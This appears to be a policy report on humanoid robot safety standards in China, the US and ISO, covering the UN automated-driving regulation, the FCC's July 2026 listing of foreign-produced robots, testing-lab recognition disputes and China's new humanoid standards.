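| Vote needed | Qualified majority | Consensus, meaning that no member present and voting objects |
| Approvals | Members that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals under it | Members need not accept each other's approvals |
| United States and China | Neither is a member | Both are members |
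| Automated driving in 2026 | A draft regulation, adopted unless more than one-fifth of members object within six months of 30 July | A global technical regulation, established on 24 June |

The United States accepted the 1998 agreement in 1999 and China in 2000, according to the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998). Because the agreement works by consensus, either country could have blocked the new regulation. Both voted for it, along with the European Union, Japan, Russia and seven others, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a site that collects vehicle-regulation documents. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The United States and China had no vote on the parallel regulation under the 1958 agreement. That regulation has the same technical requirements and was still pending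 when the United Nations (2026) notified its members.

China, the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and the European Commission jointly chaired the group that drafted the global driverless vehicle rules, which held 35 meetings in two years, 24 of them entirely online. François Guichard, secretary of the responsible UN working party, said the rules would replace fragmented national approaches with a common framework, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

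The regulation also covers how to approve software that nobody can check line by line, a problem shared by committees writing standards for humanoid robots. It requires a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor its vehicles after sale. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). A robot committee could borrow most of these requirements for a learned balance controller.

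A government that votes for a regulation takes on modest duties. Under Article 7 of the 1998 agreement, it must put the regulation through its own rule-making process and try to decide quickly. It may then decline to adopt the regulation if it gives its reasons in writing within 60 days. If it has not decided after a year, it must report on its progress. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road safety agency, NHTSA, described the duty even more loosely, as starting a process to incorporate "parts or all" of the text. The agency also asked the public whether the draft conflicted with existing American standards.

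China published its mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, only five weeks after the vote, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), the standard aligns with the UN regulation but goes further. It distinguishes more finely between cars that need a driver on standby and cars that do not, requires more information for users, and sets test scenarios based on Chinese traffic. Third parties must also carry out confirmatory tests. SESEC advised European companies to identify the differences and work out what they would cost.

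A manufacturer that met the UN regulation would have done much of the work needed to comply in China, but not all of it. That is much easier than meeting two unrelated sets of rules, and it is probably the best outcome robot makers can expect under this forecast. Agreement was also easier for vehicles in some ways than it is for humanoids. Vehicle regulators already had a treaty, a permanent forum and about a decade of earlier work on automated driving. They agreed on a general text about how a company shows that its system is safe, which left each country free to fill in the details. A humanoid standard has to specify some of those details, such as what the robot does when someone presses the stop button.

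### Leadership as a source of advantage

Even if all this is true, a skeptic could still see the two countries as rivals inside the committees. A country that leads an ISO project can choose the topic and prepare the draft that others comment on. The Pudong government says it wants to "integrate Chinese standards into the global system" through projects like the dataset standard. China's 2024 guidelines on AI standards, as translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, mention the internationalization of standards in the same sentence as the goal of seizing opportunities in the AI industry.

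The dataset standard shows how an advantage could arise. Liu and colleagues cite an AgiBot collection of just over one million recorded robot movements, totaling nearly 3,000 hours. If the final text happened to match the way AgiBot labels its recordings, AgiBot could comply with little work, while an American rival would have to relabel its whole archive. Liu and colleagues say that the standard should not impose any one robot design, learning method or way of collecting data, and the experts from other countries can hold them to that.

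The skeptic is right that countries want to lead international standards for their own benefit, but that motive does not by itself point to a split. A country gains from leading an international standard only if other countries adopt it, and it cannot get a draft through ISO without the votes of many other members. It therefore has reason to write a draft that its rivals can accept. A split becomes more likely when one side concludes that it can no longer win a fair share of the arguments, because it then sees the committee as serving the other side and begins to see a national standard as safer.

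Both governments could claim the global regulation on automated driving as a success. China's industry ministry said that China had led the drafting of its core contents, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In Geneva, the American representative thanked the working party's chairman and the American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, for their leadership in developing the regulation.

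## The case that testing and market access will split while the text stays shared

Cars already show how two countries can agree on a safety text and still keep each other's products out. In June 2026 the United States voted with China for the same global rules on automated driving. A Chinese car that meets those rules could still be barred from sale in the United States, because the Commerce Department has a rule against connected vehicles with ties to China or Russia. That rule applies to software from model year 2027 and to connectivity hardware from model year 2030, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

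The third forecast is that humanoids will follow the same pattern. Engineers would agree on how a robot must stop and how hard it may hit someone, while the two governments would refuse to recognize each other's laboratories or admit each other's products. This is plausible largely because different people make these decisions. Robot engineers draft and debate the text at ISO. Security officials decide which foreign machines may enter the country, and they can do that without consulting the standard's fall test. A government also gives up little by agreeing to a text if it has another way to keep out robots it distrusts.

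Most of the evidence comes from the FCC, which has restricted foreign laboratories since 2025 and foreign robots since July 2026.

### How the FCC shut out new foreign robots

On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a written determination that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The next day, the FCC added the devices to its Covered List, which it keeps under a 2019 law and which names equipment that security agencies consider such a risk. The commission cannot add to the list on its own and must act on the agencies' determinations (FCC, 2026).

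FCC rules forbid new authorizations for anything on the list, so new models of foreign-produced robots lost access to the American market immediately.

Until December 2025, the FCC used the list mainly against named companies, such as Huawei. It then added foreign-made drones as a whole category, followed by consumer routers in March 2026. Power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, joined the list on the same day as robots. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes this as an expansion from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of technology.

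A machine is an advanced robotic device if it meets all four of these conditions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*:

- It can move or navigate on the ground.
- It can operate at a distance from a human operator, whether it follows commands, its own sensors or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

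The network connection must reach at least 200 kilobits per second, which ordinary Bluetooth does. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and it includes AI model weights.

Any humanoid on sale today is likely to meet all four conditions. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers can too, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). In August the FCC added that automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that follow set paths around warehouses, may also count, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

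The definition leaves out drones and connected cars, which other American rules cover, as well as rail vehicles, underwater robots, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial robots. A factory in Ohio can therefore still import a new Chinese arm and bolt it to the floor. The same arm on a mobile base would be on the list, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*. The list does not address the risk of physical injury, though either version could crush a worker's hand.

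### What counts as foreign

The security agencies borrowed their test of origin from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. A robot is exempt from the list if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

Suppose the components in the Ohio company's humanoid cost $20,000. The company buys joint motors from abroad for $6,000 and a foreign battery for $1,500, so American parts make up 62.5% of the cost and the robot counts as foreign. If the company finds an American battery at the same price, the share rises to 70% and the robot counts as American. In 2029 the same robot would count as foreign again. If the two batteries perform alike, the robot would stop, balance and fall the same way in all three cases.

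Parts from allies, such as motors from Japan, count against the robot as much as parts from China do, because the agencies chose the civilian purchasing rule rather than the military one, which gives credit for parts from certain partner countries. The manufacturer's nationality and where the robot was designed don't matter.

Lawyers disagree about whether this test's 65% requirement applies to every robot. Morrison Foerster points out that the purchasing rule waives the requirement for commercial products sold off the shelf. If the waiver carries over to the Covered List, a company could assemble a humanoid in Ohio almost entirely from Chinese parts and sell it freely. K&L Gates, relying on the FCC's published answers to questions, treats 65% as a requirement for any robot to stay off the list this way. The answer could determine whether an American company that depends on Chinese motors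 can sell its robots.

The robot listing covers only complete devices, so Chinese parts that a company buys separately are not on the list. The drone listing covers eight categories of critical components. Under a separate rule that took effect in October 2026, the FCC also refuses some products that contain logic chips from companies named on the list. Listing complete foreign robots does not extend that rule to parts from other Chinese firms.

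### Existing robots, updates and exemptions

Companies can keep making, importing and selling robots that the FCC authorized before 28 July 2026, and owners can keep using them.

Since December 2025, FCC rules had barred makers of listed equipment from using the usual simplified procedures to change it, even for security patches. On the day of the robot listing, the commission's engineering office waived that ban for software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include all updates that keep a device working, and the waiver will last until at least 1 January 2029, according to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026).

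The waiver does not cover hardware. If a company learns that its humanoid tends to fall when turning with a heavy box, it can probably send out a software update to improve the robot's balance, but it may need separate permission to fit a stronger ankle motor. A security rule could therefore delay a physical safety fix, although the FCC has shown it will grant exceptions. In October 2026 it issued the first waiver for hardware changes to a robot already on the market, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reported that Intel received the waiver for foreign-made factory robots.

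A new foreign model needs Conditional Approval, which only the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, can grant. Companies must apply by 1 January 2028. They must disclose their owners, list the robot's components and submit a plan with dates for moving production to the United States, including planned investment, hiring and factory space. The department then makes a final decision after considering whether the robot threatens national security, whether it makes supply chains less resilient, and whether the company is committed to manufacturing in America.

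Morrison Foerster thinks approval is highly unlikely for a robot whose supply chain relies significantly on China. In other product categories, companies from the United States and allied countries have received most of the approvals. Chi (2026), in *FCC's ban on imports of Chinese advanced robots, power inverters*, also reported that the FCC was expected to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. The ban formally covers German and Japanese robots, but it will probably mainly affect Chinese ones.

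The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company may import for research and development without authorization, from 4,000 to 40. Forty would be plenty for a laboratory studying how humanoids fall when pushed, but too few for a trial across a chain of warehouses, where rare failures are most likely to appear.

Federal agencies can still buy foreign robots because the listing doesn't apply to government purchases. But a defense bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would restrict the Pentagon's purchases of humanoids from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

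### Does the ban fit the danger?

The security agencies gave two main reasons for the listing. The first was that hostile actors might use data from foreign robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots", as the FCC (2026) quoted the agencies in its public notice. The second was that the United States could come to depend on machines that another country can withhold.

They had published evidence for the first concern. K&L Gates describes three cases that the agencies cited:

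- In early 2026, researchers found a flaw that gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including live camera pictures, sound and maps of people's homes.
- In September 2025, a published attack on Unitree robots allowed an intruder to take over one machine and look for others nearby, so that an infection might spread from robot to robot.
- In April 2025, a report identified what may have been a factory-installed backdoor in foreign four-legged robots, which gave remote control and access to the camera.

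These findings matter for physical safety as well as privacy. An intruder who controls a 70-kilogram humanoid can make it swing an arm or fall on someone, even if it performed well in laboratory tests.

Testing a robot before sale also cannot rule out harmful changes to its software later. The maker can replace the software that a laboratory examined, and a government might order the maker to add something harmful. This is a good argument for judging a robot partly by who controls its maker.

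However, the FCC's rule does not depend on who controls the maker. A Chinese company could build humanoids in Ohio with enough American parts and run them on software written in Shenzhen, and the robots would not be on the list. A German company with excellent security would need the Pentagon's permission to sell a robot built in Munich. Commerce's rule on connected cars, which is based on ties to China or Russia, fits the stated worry about espionage much better.

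The rule also lets a model with a known security flaw stay on sale if the FCC authorized it before 28 July 2026, but bars a redesigned, more secure successor from the same foreign factory. The waiver for updates reduces this problem because makers can patch the older robots. But a hostile maker could also use updates to introduce malicious code, so the waiver leaves some of the risk that the ban was meant to remove.

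A rule based on tested security might instead require a separate key for every robot, updates that only the maker can sign, an independent attempt to break in and a deadline for fixing any flaw found. Some Chinese robots would pass and some American ones would fail. The rule would not remove the fear of a future order from Beijing, but it would address careless engineering, which seems the more likely explanation for at least some of the published flaws.

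A rule based on place of production makes more sense as a response to dependence. If American warehouses came to rely on Chinese humanoids, China could cut off new robots or spare parts during a dispute. It applied this kind of pressure on 5 August 2026, when it tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States. A rule that counts the cost of American components addresses dependence directly, but it treats Japanese motors as foreign too, and it is hard to see why they should be as worrying as Chinese ones.

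Supporters of the ban are open about its commercial purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it primarily a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates for American manufacturers. In one of the supporting statements the FCC published, Brendan Schulman, who runs policy at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, praised it as "an impactful policy in support of the domestic robotics industry and national security". Governments often pursue both aims, and the commercial aim helps explain why officials check where a robot's parts come from rather than how good its encryption is.

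### The laboratories that test a robot's radio

The FCC regulates communications, so its equipment authorization covers a robot's radio emissions and does not test its stability or grip force. A laboratory checks which frequencies the robot's Wi-Fi or Bluetooth transmitter uses, how strong the signal is, whether it interferes with other equipment and, where relevant, how much radio energy reaches people nearby. A private certification body reviews the results and issues the certificate. Accreditation bodies confirm that the laboratories are competent.

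The United States has mutual recognition agreements for this kind of testing with the European Union, Japan and several other partners, but not with China. For years that made little practical difference, because the FCC recognized accredited laboratories in China anyway. The FCC estimated that manufacturers tested about 75% of electronics there.

In May 2025 the commission voted to stop recognizing laboratories and certifiers that foreign adversaries own or control, and that September it began proceedings against seven laboratories it linked to the Chinese government. These actions did not affect most laboratories in China, since private or foreign companies own many of them.

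On 30 April 2026 the commission advanced a much broader plan to stop recognizing testing and certification bodies in any country without a mutual recognition agreement, according to Ren's *China asks US to revoke proposed restrictive steps against telecom carriers* (2026). It adopted new restrictions on 29 October. From 1 December 2028 it will no longer recognize laboratories, certifiers or accreditation bodies in China and other "non-reciprocal economies", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). The restriction depends on location, so a laboratory in Shenzhen would lose its recognition even if an American or German company owned it.

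| FCC measure | Adopted or proposed | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| No recognition for laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control | Adopted May 2025 | In force |
| No authorization for new foreign-produced robots without Conditional Approval | Added to the Covered List 28 July 2026 | In force |
| No authorization for some devices with logic chips from companies named on the list | Adopted July 2026 | In force since 13 October 2026 |
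| No recognition for any laboratory in China or another "non-reciprocal" economy | Proposed April 2026, adopted 29 October 2026 | 1 December 2028 |
| Research imports of foreign robots cut from 4,000 to 40 | Proposed July 2026 | No date yet |

The laboratory rule will affect complete humanoids less than these dates suggest. A new Chinese humanoid cannot get authorization no matter where its maker has it tested, and an American company that builds robots in Ohio has little reason to send them to Shenzhen for a radio test. The rule matters more for parts, because many robots use a ready-made radio module that has its own authorization. A supplier that now tests new modules in China will have to test them elsewhere after 2028. China's commerce ministry predicts higher testing costs and slower product cycles. That seems right for electronics in general, but the cost per robot would probably be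 small because a module maker can spread the cost of one test over many units.

### Who may test for the Chinese market

China has long controlled its own compulsory tests more tightly. Its certification administration designates which bodies may certify products that need the CCC mark and which laboratories may test them. If officials put humanoids or their components on the CCC list, the Ohio company would need a certificate from one of these bodies, and a report from its usual American laboratory would not be enough by itself.

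American certifiers had a modest role after a CCC certificate was issued. The certificate requires follow-up visits to the factory, where an inspector checks that production still matches the approved sample. Chinese certification bodies had entrusted some of these visits to American certifiers.

China suspended that work on 5 August 2026 as part of its response to the FCC and to separate American trade measures. The certification administration announced the suspension, according to the Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). The same package included the tighter controls on drone exports and a national security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026).

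The commerce ministry also put the American testing company Compliance Testing LLC on its countermeasure list and accused it of helping the FCC. People and organizations in China may no longer do business with the firm, according to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026). This is a new kind of risk for laboratories, because a firm that advises one government on whom to trust with testing may lose its customers in the other country.

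None of these measures bans American robots. China had condemned the listing on 30 July as discrimination against its companies, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026), but its retaliation targeted other products and testing. This may be because so few American humanoids are on sale in China that a ban would achieve little.

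After the October vote the ministry said that it had repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement and that the United States had responded negatively. It also threatened further measures. The offer deserves some skepticism because China would gain more from an agreement. Chinese laboratories had a large American business to lose, while American laboratories had only a small role in Chinese certification. But if the problem is, as the FCC argues, that China doesn't accept American tests, an agreement is the obvious remedy, and negotiators could try to reach one before December 2028.

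### Is this a split in safety standards?

The requirements themselves will not split. The FCC has not said how a humanoid must stop, how fast it may move near people or what should happen when it loses its balance. American engineers can still vote for ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots, and American warehouse operators can still require it in their contracts. Even on cybersecurity, the robot listing sets no technical requirement that Chinese rules could contradict.

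Recognition of test results has split for radio equipment, but not yet for tests of falls, crushing or emergency stops. In the United States, private parties mostly decide whether to accept those safety tests, so a warehouse owner or an insurer may accept a fall test from a laboratory in Shanghai if they trust it. Accreditation bodies in both countries also belong to an international arrangement whose members treat each other's accredited laboratories as competent. The FCC's vote does not change the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's separate program for electrical safety.

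China could split safety testing more easily than the United States could. If it makes its planned humanoid standards mandatory and then requires certificates from its designated bodies, a foreign company would have to repeat its fall tests there even if the Chinese text matched ISO's word for word. The suspension of factory inspections is a small step in that direction, and it shows that Beijing will use product certification to retaliate in an unrelated dispute.

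Only market access has clearly split so far, and mainly on the American side. An exporter can redesign a robot to meet a different standard, but a Chinese exporter blocked by the Covered List has to move production to America or persuade the Pentagon to make an exception. The two barriers may still feel the same to the exporter, since either one keeps the robot from being sold.

It is harder to predict whether the text will stay shared once the market is closed. A common standard saves less money for companies that can't sell in each other's countries, and officials who are retaliating over laboratories may be less willing to compromise at ISO. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, which largely follows the UN text, gives some reason for optimism. China published it on 30 July 2026, the same day that the commerce ministry condemned the robot listing. Officials must have prepared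 it long before the FCC acted, so it is weak evidence of how they will treat the next robot standard, but they did not hold it back because of the dispute.

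## Whether Chinese, American and ISO requirements conflict today

As of early December 2026, no published Chinese standard is known to require anything of a humanoid robot that an American or ISO standard forbids. This is mostly because the documents most likely to conflict do not exist yet. ISO is still drafting its standard for robots that balance, and China's industry ministry proposed mandatory safety standards for humanoids only on 2 December. Standards for older kinds of robots are more developed, and both countries have taken many of them from the same ISO texts.

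### How the older ISO standards became national ones

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had two parts, one on industrial robots and one on their installation. The trade body now called the Association for Advancing Automation (A3) combined them into a single American standard and barely changed the requirements. China made each part a separate mandatory standard.

| ISO document | American version | Chinese version |
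|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1, industrial robots | R15.06-2012, from ISO's 2011 edition | GB 11291.1-2011, from ISO's 2006 edition |
| ISO 10218-2, robot installations | R15.06-2012, from ISO's 2011 edition | GB 11291.2-2013, from ISO's 2011 edition |
| ISO/TS 15066 (2016), robots working beside people | Technical report R15.606-2016 | GB/T 36008-2018 |
| ISO 13482 (2014), personal care robots | A separate standard, UL 3300 | GB/T 36530-2018 |

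All four Chinese standards reproduce ISO's requirements, but they came out two to five years after the ISO editions they copied. ISO replaced its 2006 standard for industrial robots within months after China adopted it. The American and Chinese standards for the same factory arm were then based on different editions, although neither government had intended them to differ.

The cycle has since started again. ISO put *Robotics — Safety requirements* to its final ballot in October 2024 and published the new edition of both parts in 2025. The new edition has more detailed rules on the reliability of safety functions and covers cybersecurity where an attack could lead to an injury. A3 published the American version, R15.06-2025, the same year and planned to add a part, absent from ISO's version, for companies that use robots. If China takes as long as before, it will publish its version between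 2027 and 2030.

The two countries diverged more on robots that work among the public. China copied ISO 13482, which covers machines such as mobile servants and wearable walking aids, as a recommended standard. In the United States, the safety organization UL wrote its own standard, UL 3300, for robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain people. ISO's revision of 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. It extends the standard from personal care to commercial service robots and bases its requirements partly on the conditions of physical contact, which makes it the closest ISO text for a humanoid in a shop.

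China has usually copied ISO's robot safety texts when ISO finished first, which gives some support to the forecast of convergence, but China may finish its humanoid standards before ISO does.

### What the ISO draft covers

ISO's draft 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. They can have any number of legs, wheels and arms. The draft is meant to cover all significant hazards when people use the robot as intended or misuse it in ways the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

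ISO therefore defines the product by how it stays upright, while China defines it largely by its shape. The industry ministry's August draft guideline describes humanoids as AI-driven machines "with human-like forms and capabilities", according to Xinhua. A human-like torso on a broad four-wheeled base would stay standing in a power cut, so ISO 25785-1 would not cover it, but Chinese humanoid standards probably would. ISO 25785-1 would cover a four-legged inspection robot, but Chinese humanoid standards probably would not. The Ohio company's walking humanoid would come under both.

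Besides robots used outside industrial workplaces, the ISO draft excludes several types of machine:

- robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid that someone steers remotely the whole time;
- robots that people ride or wear;
- road vehicles, and robots that fly or travel in water;
- commercial and industrial floor cleaners.

The ISO draft also leaves out the hazards of places and tasks including extreme climates, freezers, strong magnetic fields, underground sites, explosive atmospheres, nuclear plants and the handling of molten metal or acid. These include some of the dangerous jobs that people most want robots to do. China is already writing a standard for humanoids in one such setting, electrical substations. The proposal would set specifications in eight areas and rules for managing the robots throughout their deployment, according to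 *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026). If the ISO draft keeps its exclusion for strong magnetic fields, the Chinese standard could cover hazards that the ISO standard doesn't, without contradicting it.

ISO plans a Part 2, to be developed separately, on integrating the robot into a particular application. A company that installs humanoids in a warehouse will need both parts.

In June 2026, the draft of ISO 25785-1 was at the committee stage and under consultation. According to Novanta, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in mid-2028. Mike Oitzman of The Robot Report had earlier expected safety standards to take another two to three years and advised humanoid developers to secure funding through 2027, a date that now looks slightly too early.

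ISO has not published any limits on force, speed or stopping distance from the draft. Some may come from other projects. According to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, work began in June 2025 on ISO 15066-1, which concerns new thresholds for physical contact between robots and people. Another ISO working draft, also titled *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots.

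### American work alongside ISO

The United States has no rival text to ISO 25785-1. A3's existing standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, was written with wheeled machines in mind. A3 also runs the American group that prepares positions for ISO's robotics committee, and it would be the natural body to adopt the finished standard, as it did with ISO 10218. American makers disagree about how strict the ISO draft should be.

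UL's standards matter most for electrical and fire safety, and for robots used around the public. UL 3300 is probably the closest American counterpart to ISO 13482, so a humanoid receptionist might be assessed against UL 3300 in the United States and against a standard based on ISO 13482 in China. The two documents divide the subject differently, so the maker would have to duplicate paperwork, but it could design a robot that meets both.

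IEEE and ASTM are working mainly on how to describe and measure humanoids. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the results of IEEE's study group, which looked at how to classify humanoids, measure their stability and assess their interaction with people. ASTM's subcommittee on legged robots develops test methods. A test method might specify how hard to push a robot and where, so Chinese laboratories could use it even if their ministry chose a different pass mark.

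### China's plan for standards

In February 2026 MIIT/TC08, the industry ministry's committee on humanoids, published the *Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 Edition)*. Robotics and Automation News presented it as a "new rulebook" that mandates emergency stops and limits force, "ensuring a robot arm cannot crush a human finger". This is a misreading. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, described the system as a top-level design and reported that the committee would next develop standards within it. The system is a plan that sorts future standards into six parts:

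- **Foundations:** general rules and guidance that apply to every robot.
- **Brain-inspired and intelligent computing:** the robot's planning and movement software, its data, and the training and deployment of its models.
- **Limbs and components:** torsos, arms, legs and hands, along with motors, sensors and communication modules.
- **Complete machines and systems:** how the hardware and software work together.
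- **Applications:** development, operation and maintenance in particular settings.
- **Safety and ethics:** requirements across the robot's whole life.

None of the 14 standards for embodied AI and humanoids that SESEC listed was finished, which confirms that the system was only a plan. Three were out for comment, two were awaiting approval, five were being drafted and others were at an earlier stage. The Chinese authorities had canceled one, on grading the intelligence of embodied AI.

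Grading came up again in August, when the ministry proposed its target of at least 100 key standards by 2028. Its draft guideline calls for a standard method of grading what humanoids can do, and for rules on identity codes, ethics and social impact. The ministry also wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards. This guideline is a plan too, and the public had until 23 September to comment on it.

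The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center published a grading scheme for robots, T/CIE 298-2025, in May 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News. It covers perception, decisions, physical performance and cooperation, with grades from L1, for simple programmed actions, to L5, for full autonomy in any environment. A high grade doesn't mean a robot is safe. A slow 10-kilogram companion robot and an industrial humanoid that can lift 50 kilograms and run at 15 kilometers per hour could both be L5, so the article proposes rating potential harm separately. An American buyer could ignore the Chinese grade or use it as product information, and neither would conflict with ISO's safety rules.

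### China's first finished humanoid standards

China has finished the six national humanoid standards that take effect in April 2027. Officials approved the first projects for development in April 2025, according to the Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025), and released the results about 18 months later. All six are recommended standards, and the national committee on robot standardization led the work, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). The committee is separate from MIIT/TC08.

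Five of the standards set technical requirements. One is general, and the other four cover perception, decision-making, motion control and handling objects. The sixth covers simulation platforms for testing. CCTV.com reported that this standard sets a common test method so that evaluators can reproduce each other's results. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that companies helped draft the standards, including Daimon Robotics, which makes vision-based touch sensors.

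*Beijing Daily* published some of the figures in an interview with E Lei (*从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026). E Lei heads standards work at the Beijing innovation center, which led the drafting of the part on motion control.

| Subject | Figure in the Chinese standards |
|---|---|
| Updates on the robot's own posture and joints | At least 200 per second |
| Calculation of whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds per cycle |
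| Control of each joint | Preferably at most 1 millisecond per cycle |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on flat ground | At least 1 meter per second |
| Picking up rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Picking up soft or fragile objects | At least 85% success |
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% |
| Speed near people | Suggested maximum of 0.5 meters per second |

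Only the last figure is clearly a safety limit. The others mostly set how well a robot must work to be useful, and E describes the numbers as minimum requirements. Some of them affect safety indirectly, but slow calculation of a robot's movements would add little to its stopping distance, because at 0.5 meters per second it travels one centimeter during a 20-millisecond cycle.

These standards don't settle how to certify a learned controller either. The 95% accuracy in the Chinese test allows one error in 20, while the usual grade for safety functions allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A robot can meet both figures because they measure different things, but an American safety engineer could learn very little about rare, dangerous failures from a pass on the Chinese test.

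According to the part on decision-making, its drafters did not adopt an international text because no comparable foreign standard existed. That explanation is reasonable, but China now has its own text to defend if ISO takes up the subject later.

China has a separate benchmark for embodied AI, YD/T 6770-2026, which took effect on 1 June 2026. It specifies how to set up simulated and real environments, build a library of tasks, run the tests and calculate the scores, according to *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (Guo, 2026). *Securities Times* reported that drafting had begun on a series of national test methods for humanoids. If those methods cover falls and emergency stops, they could matter more for compatibility with ISO standards than anything China has published so far.

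### The nine mandatory proposals

Unlike the six published standards, the nine that the industry ministry (MIIT) proposed on 2 December would be compulsory. They are at a very early stage, and MIIT is accepting objections to starting the projects until 9 December. One covers ethics and the other eight cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine, according to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*.

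The ministry has revealed most about the ethics standard, which is aimed at robots in close contact with people, for example in home care, elderly care and childcare. Xinhua (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, listed the planned requirements:

- The robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It would need a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode, and could not encourage users to depend on it emotionally.
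- Users would have to confirm before any intimate physical contact.
- The robot would have to protect people automatically in private settings, encrypt biometric data such as faces and voices, and delete stored data within set periods.
- Whoever scraps the robot would have to destroy its data irreversibly.

China's science ministry had issued broader ethics guidelines two days earlier, on 30 November. Under them, developers should put a prominent marker on intelligent robots and not imitate human identity in ways that could mislead people, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). People should also be able to take control and suspend, adjust or end the robot's operation. The guidelines cover research and development, so they don't set a test that a finished robot must pass.

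American robot standards have no equivalent to the emotional off switch, but American experts have noticed the problem. Prather, for example, listed emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook. The nearest American rules are state laws on chatbots, such as California's, which requires companion chatbot companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. A maker could put China's off switch on every robot it sells without breaking such a law.

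### Identity codes

China has gone furthest beyond ISO and American practice in identifying individual robots. Under its specification for managing humanoids throughout their lives, each robot has a permanent 29-character code. According to the Beijing government, the first two characters identify the country, the next four the company, the next six the model and the last 17 the individual machine.

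Guo reported that every robot must keep the same code from the factory to the scrapyard, but also that the specification gives makers, sellers, users and regulators a reference for managing robots. The planned ethics standard would legally require every humanoid to carry a unique, tamper-proof code. The codes are meant to trace responsibility when something goes wrong. Yu Xiuming, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Guo that battery faults, collisions and loss of control were real hazards, and that companies could too easily blame each other after an accident.

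American and ISO standards generally require only a nameplate with the maker, model and serial number. The Ohio company could put the Chinese code on the same plate. Reporting the robot's repairs and movements to China's tracking platform would be a much bigger burden, but no published Chinese text is known to require that of robots working in the United States.

### The requirements side by side

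The table compares requirements for humanoids, with industrial arms in the first row for reference. "Jointly satisfiable" means that one robot could meet all the requirements even though they differ.

| Subject | China | United States | ISO | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | Copies ISO 10218 | Copies ISO 10218 | ISO 10218, revised in 2025 | The same, apart from the edition |
| Falls | Mandatory mechanical safety standard proposed | Taking part in the ISO draft | ISO 25785-1 in draft | Not yet written |
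| Contact with people | Suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s near people | ISO's contact limits for arms | Contact limits for arms, under revision | Different but jointly satisfiable |
| Emergency stop | Guidelines call for manual intervention | Taking part in the ISO draft | ISO 25785-1 in draft | Not yet written |
| Cybersecurity | Mandatory standards on cryptography and personal data proposed | ISO's rules for arms; FCC limits on foreign robots set no technical test | Rules for arms where an attack could affect safety | Not yet written |
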